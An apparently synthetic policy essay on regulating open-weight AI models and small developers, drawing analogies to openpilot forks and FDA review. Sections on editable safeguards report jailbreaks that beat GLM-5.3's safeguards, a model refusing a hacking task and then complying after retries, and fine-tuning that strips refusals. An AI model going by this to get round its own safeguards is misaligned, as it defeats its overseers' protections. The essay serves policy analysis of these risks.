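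This would be harder in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove their case there. An agency that licensed model weights on those terms would need good evidence of danger within weeks.

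The businesses around a free model are easier to regulate. Companies sell hosting for open models and products built on them, and a law can give those companies duties even if the model is free. Such a law would cover a lot of ordinary use, but not people who run the model at home.

### Incident reports can reach small developers

NHTSA had no power to approve comma.ai's devices before sale, but it received crash reports, including one from the company itself, and used such reports to open an investigation. This worked because crashes are visible and comma.ai's devices send data to the company.

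A small AI company that runs its own online service is in a similar position. It can see what customers ask for and report a serious incident. A developer who only publishes weights can't see how people use the model after they download it. AISI notes that monitoring and banning users require control over access, which this developer has given up.

Incident reporting therefore carries over to services much better than to published models. A regulator could also collect reports from hosting companies and from organizations that attackers have broken into. Even then, investigators would often struggle to connect an attack to a particular model.

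### Editable safeguards protect less

Anyone can change openpilot's driver monitoring in a fork, and comma.ai can do little except ban the fork from its servers. Tesla, by contrast, could remotely switch off its own driving software when Korean owners unlocked it. However, nobody has shown that a fork's weaker safeguards caused a crash, so the vehicle evidence on safety is limited.

The AI evidence is much better. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, and the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but independent testers had similar experiences with other open models. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, then complied after a few repeated attempts.

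These results partly reflect how little effort some developers put into safeguards. Better training would help, but users can undo it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. With enough data and training, they can do this to any model, so tamper resistance can only make it harder. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken safeguards by accident.

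Closed models can also lose their safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning removed those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers train further. But the provider of a closed model can inspect the training data, close the account or withdraw the service, as Tesla did with its driving software.

comma.ai could lock only the driver monitoring on its devices, but a model file offers no such compromise. A model's refusals are part of the same parameters as its skills, and whoever has the file can retrain all of them.

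### Someone has to be responsible for modified versions

One of the fatal crashes under investigation apparently involved FrogPilot, and no rule specifies who would have to fix a defect in that fork. Responsibility for an AI product can be spread across even more parties. One company may train the model, a hobbyist may fine-tune it, another company may host it, and a fourth party may build an agent on top.

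*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests using product liability against those who deploy modified models, along with new safety tests after modification. Liability would work reasonably well against a business, which has assets and can buy insurance. A hobbyist who gives the model away may not be liable, and an anonymous one is hard to sue.

With cars, deciding in advance who is responsible determines who sends out the fix. No one can send a fix to every copy of an AI model whose weights have been published, so the main benefit there is that a company knows before it deploys a modified model that it will have to pay for any harm.

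### A review that small teams can afford

The evidence for this lesson comes from insulin-dosing software rather than cars. Tidepool had good reasons to take a volunteer-built app through FDA review, but comma.ai has no comparable review to apply for.

Small AI developers mostly don't need permission either, so they would need an incentive to submit to a review, such as government contracts, protection from some lawsuits or a label that customers trust. The price of testing may not be the main obstacle. AISI ran each model ten times on its simulated network attack, and ten runs would cost about $460 at its estimate for GLM-5.2. Designing good tests and interpreting the results requires expensive experts, but a public institute could do that work once for many developers.

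Such a review would mostly attract careful developers who want customers. It would not attract anyone who wanted a model without safeguards, just as the FDA's route did not end home-built insulin dosing.

### Where governments could intervene

Governments could ask the companies that rent out computing power to identify customers and report large training runs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a stricter system, in which providers limit the computing power available for jobs without a verified record. Such controls are useful against someone training a model from scratch, but they would hardly affect someone running a small fine-tuning job, which looks like thousands of legitimate ones, or using a graphics card at home.

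Chips are another control point. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints even though developers lose control of published weights. Restricting chips might slow the companies that train the strongest open models, but it can't remove the models they have already released.

Model-hosting sites could refuse dangerous models, ask uploaders for identification or delay releases for testing. comma.ai has similar power over the service that installs forks on its devices. Users could still share model files directly or use a site in another country, but many casual users wouldn't bother.

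Companies with closed models can log requests, block suspicious accounts and look for distillation. But they can protect only their own models, and a determined distiller can spread its requests over many accounts.

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could even implement a ban on open weights. US officials have reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei opposes this ban because legitimate American businesses are not the people most likely to misuse such models. Every control point here except chips would likewise restrain people who follow the rules more than people who don't.

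### The case for leaving small developers free

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, makes the industry's case that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying to train one, and let many more people look for flaws. By Microsoft's count, more than 270 companies and organizations signed the letter, including the OpenClaw project.

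openpilot supports the argument about scrutiny, since researchers traced a simulated crash to specific conditions in its code. Weights are harder to understand than code, but AISI, which has no models to sell, reports that some of its own safety research requires access to them. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access and strengthen some competition. He disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

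Restrictions could also concentrate power. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and limited releases may favor a few companies and US agencies while doing little about the weak computer systems that attackers exploit. Brad Templeton similarly complained in 2016 that regulation favors large carmakers. Companies on both sides have money at stake, and Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights.

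The best argument for leaving small developers alone is that their releases may add little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical biology knowledge that could help someone cause harm before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But two open Chinese models already performed about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept little from a malicious user.

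*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains the main reply, that small increases can add up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 2 percent compared with the models already available, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the ten releases together raise the risk by about 22 percent (1.02¹⁰ − 1).

### The case for binding them

The case for stricter rules starts from the fact that nobody can take back a dangerous model once its developer publishes it, whereas a harmless model that a regulator wrongly delays can still be published a few months later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes several levels of access, and no release for a model that its developer can't release safely.

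How much this matters depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", Fortune reported. The open letter makes the same argument, that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

Amodei doubts that this holds for biology. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt. Masnick (2026) replied in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic, which has never released an open model, wants to ban everything that makes such models good.

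Software defenders have a better chance, because they can fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Defenders can therefore benefit from a powerful model without a public release, although those not selected had to wait.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long defended open models, has become less certain of that position. In April 2026, he already considered the hacking risk more concrete than earlier fears about AI (Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*). He reconsidered his view in October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He noted that the people who respond to attacks were under strain, but thought their response looked like "the system working".

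Most of this dispute concerns the first release of highly capable models, which rarely come from small developers. A hobbyist who removes the refusals from GLM-5.3 adds little danger, because attackers could already get around them most of the time. The evidence therefore favors testing the most capable models before their first release, whatever the size of the developer, and leaving alone most people who modify them. The treatment of modifiers would have to change if developers made safeguards in open models much harder to remove, because anyone who removed them and posted the result would be giving others a model they couldn't easily get.
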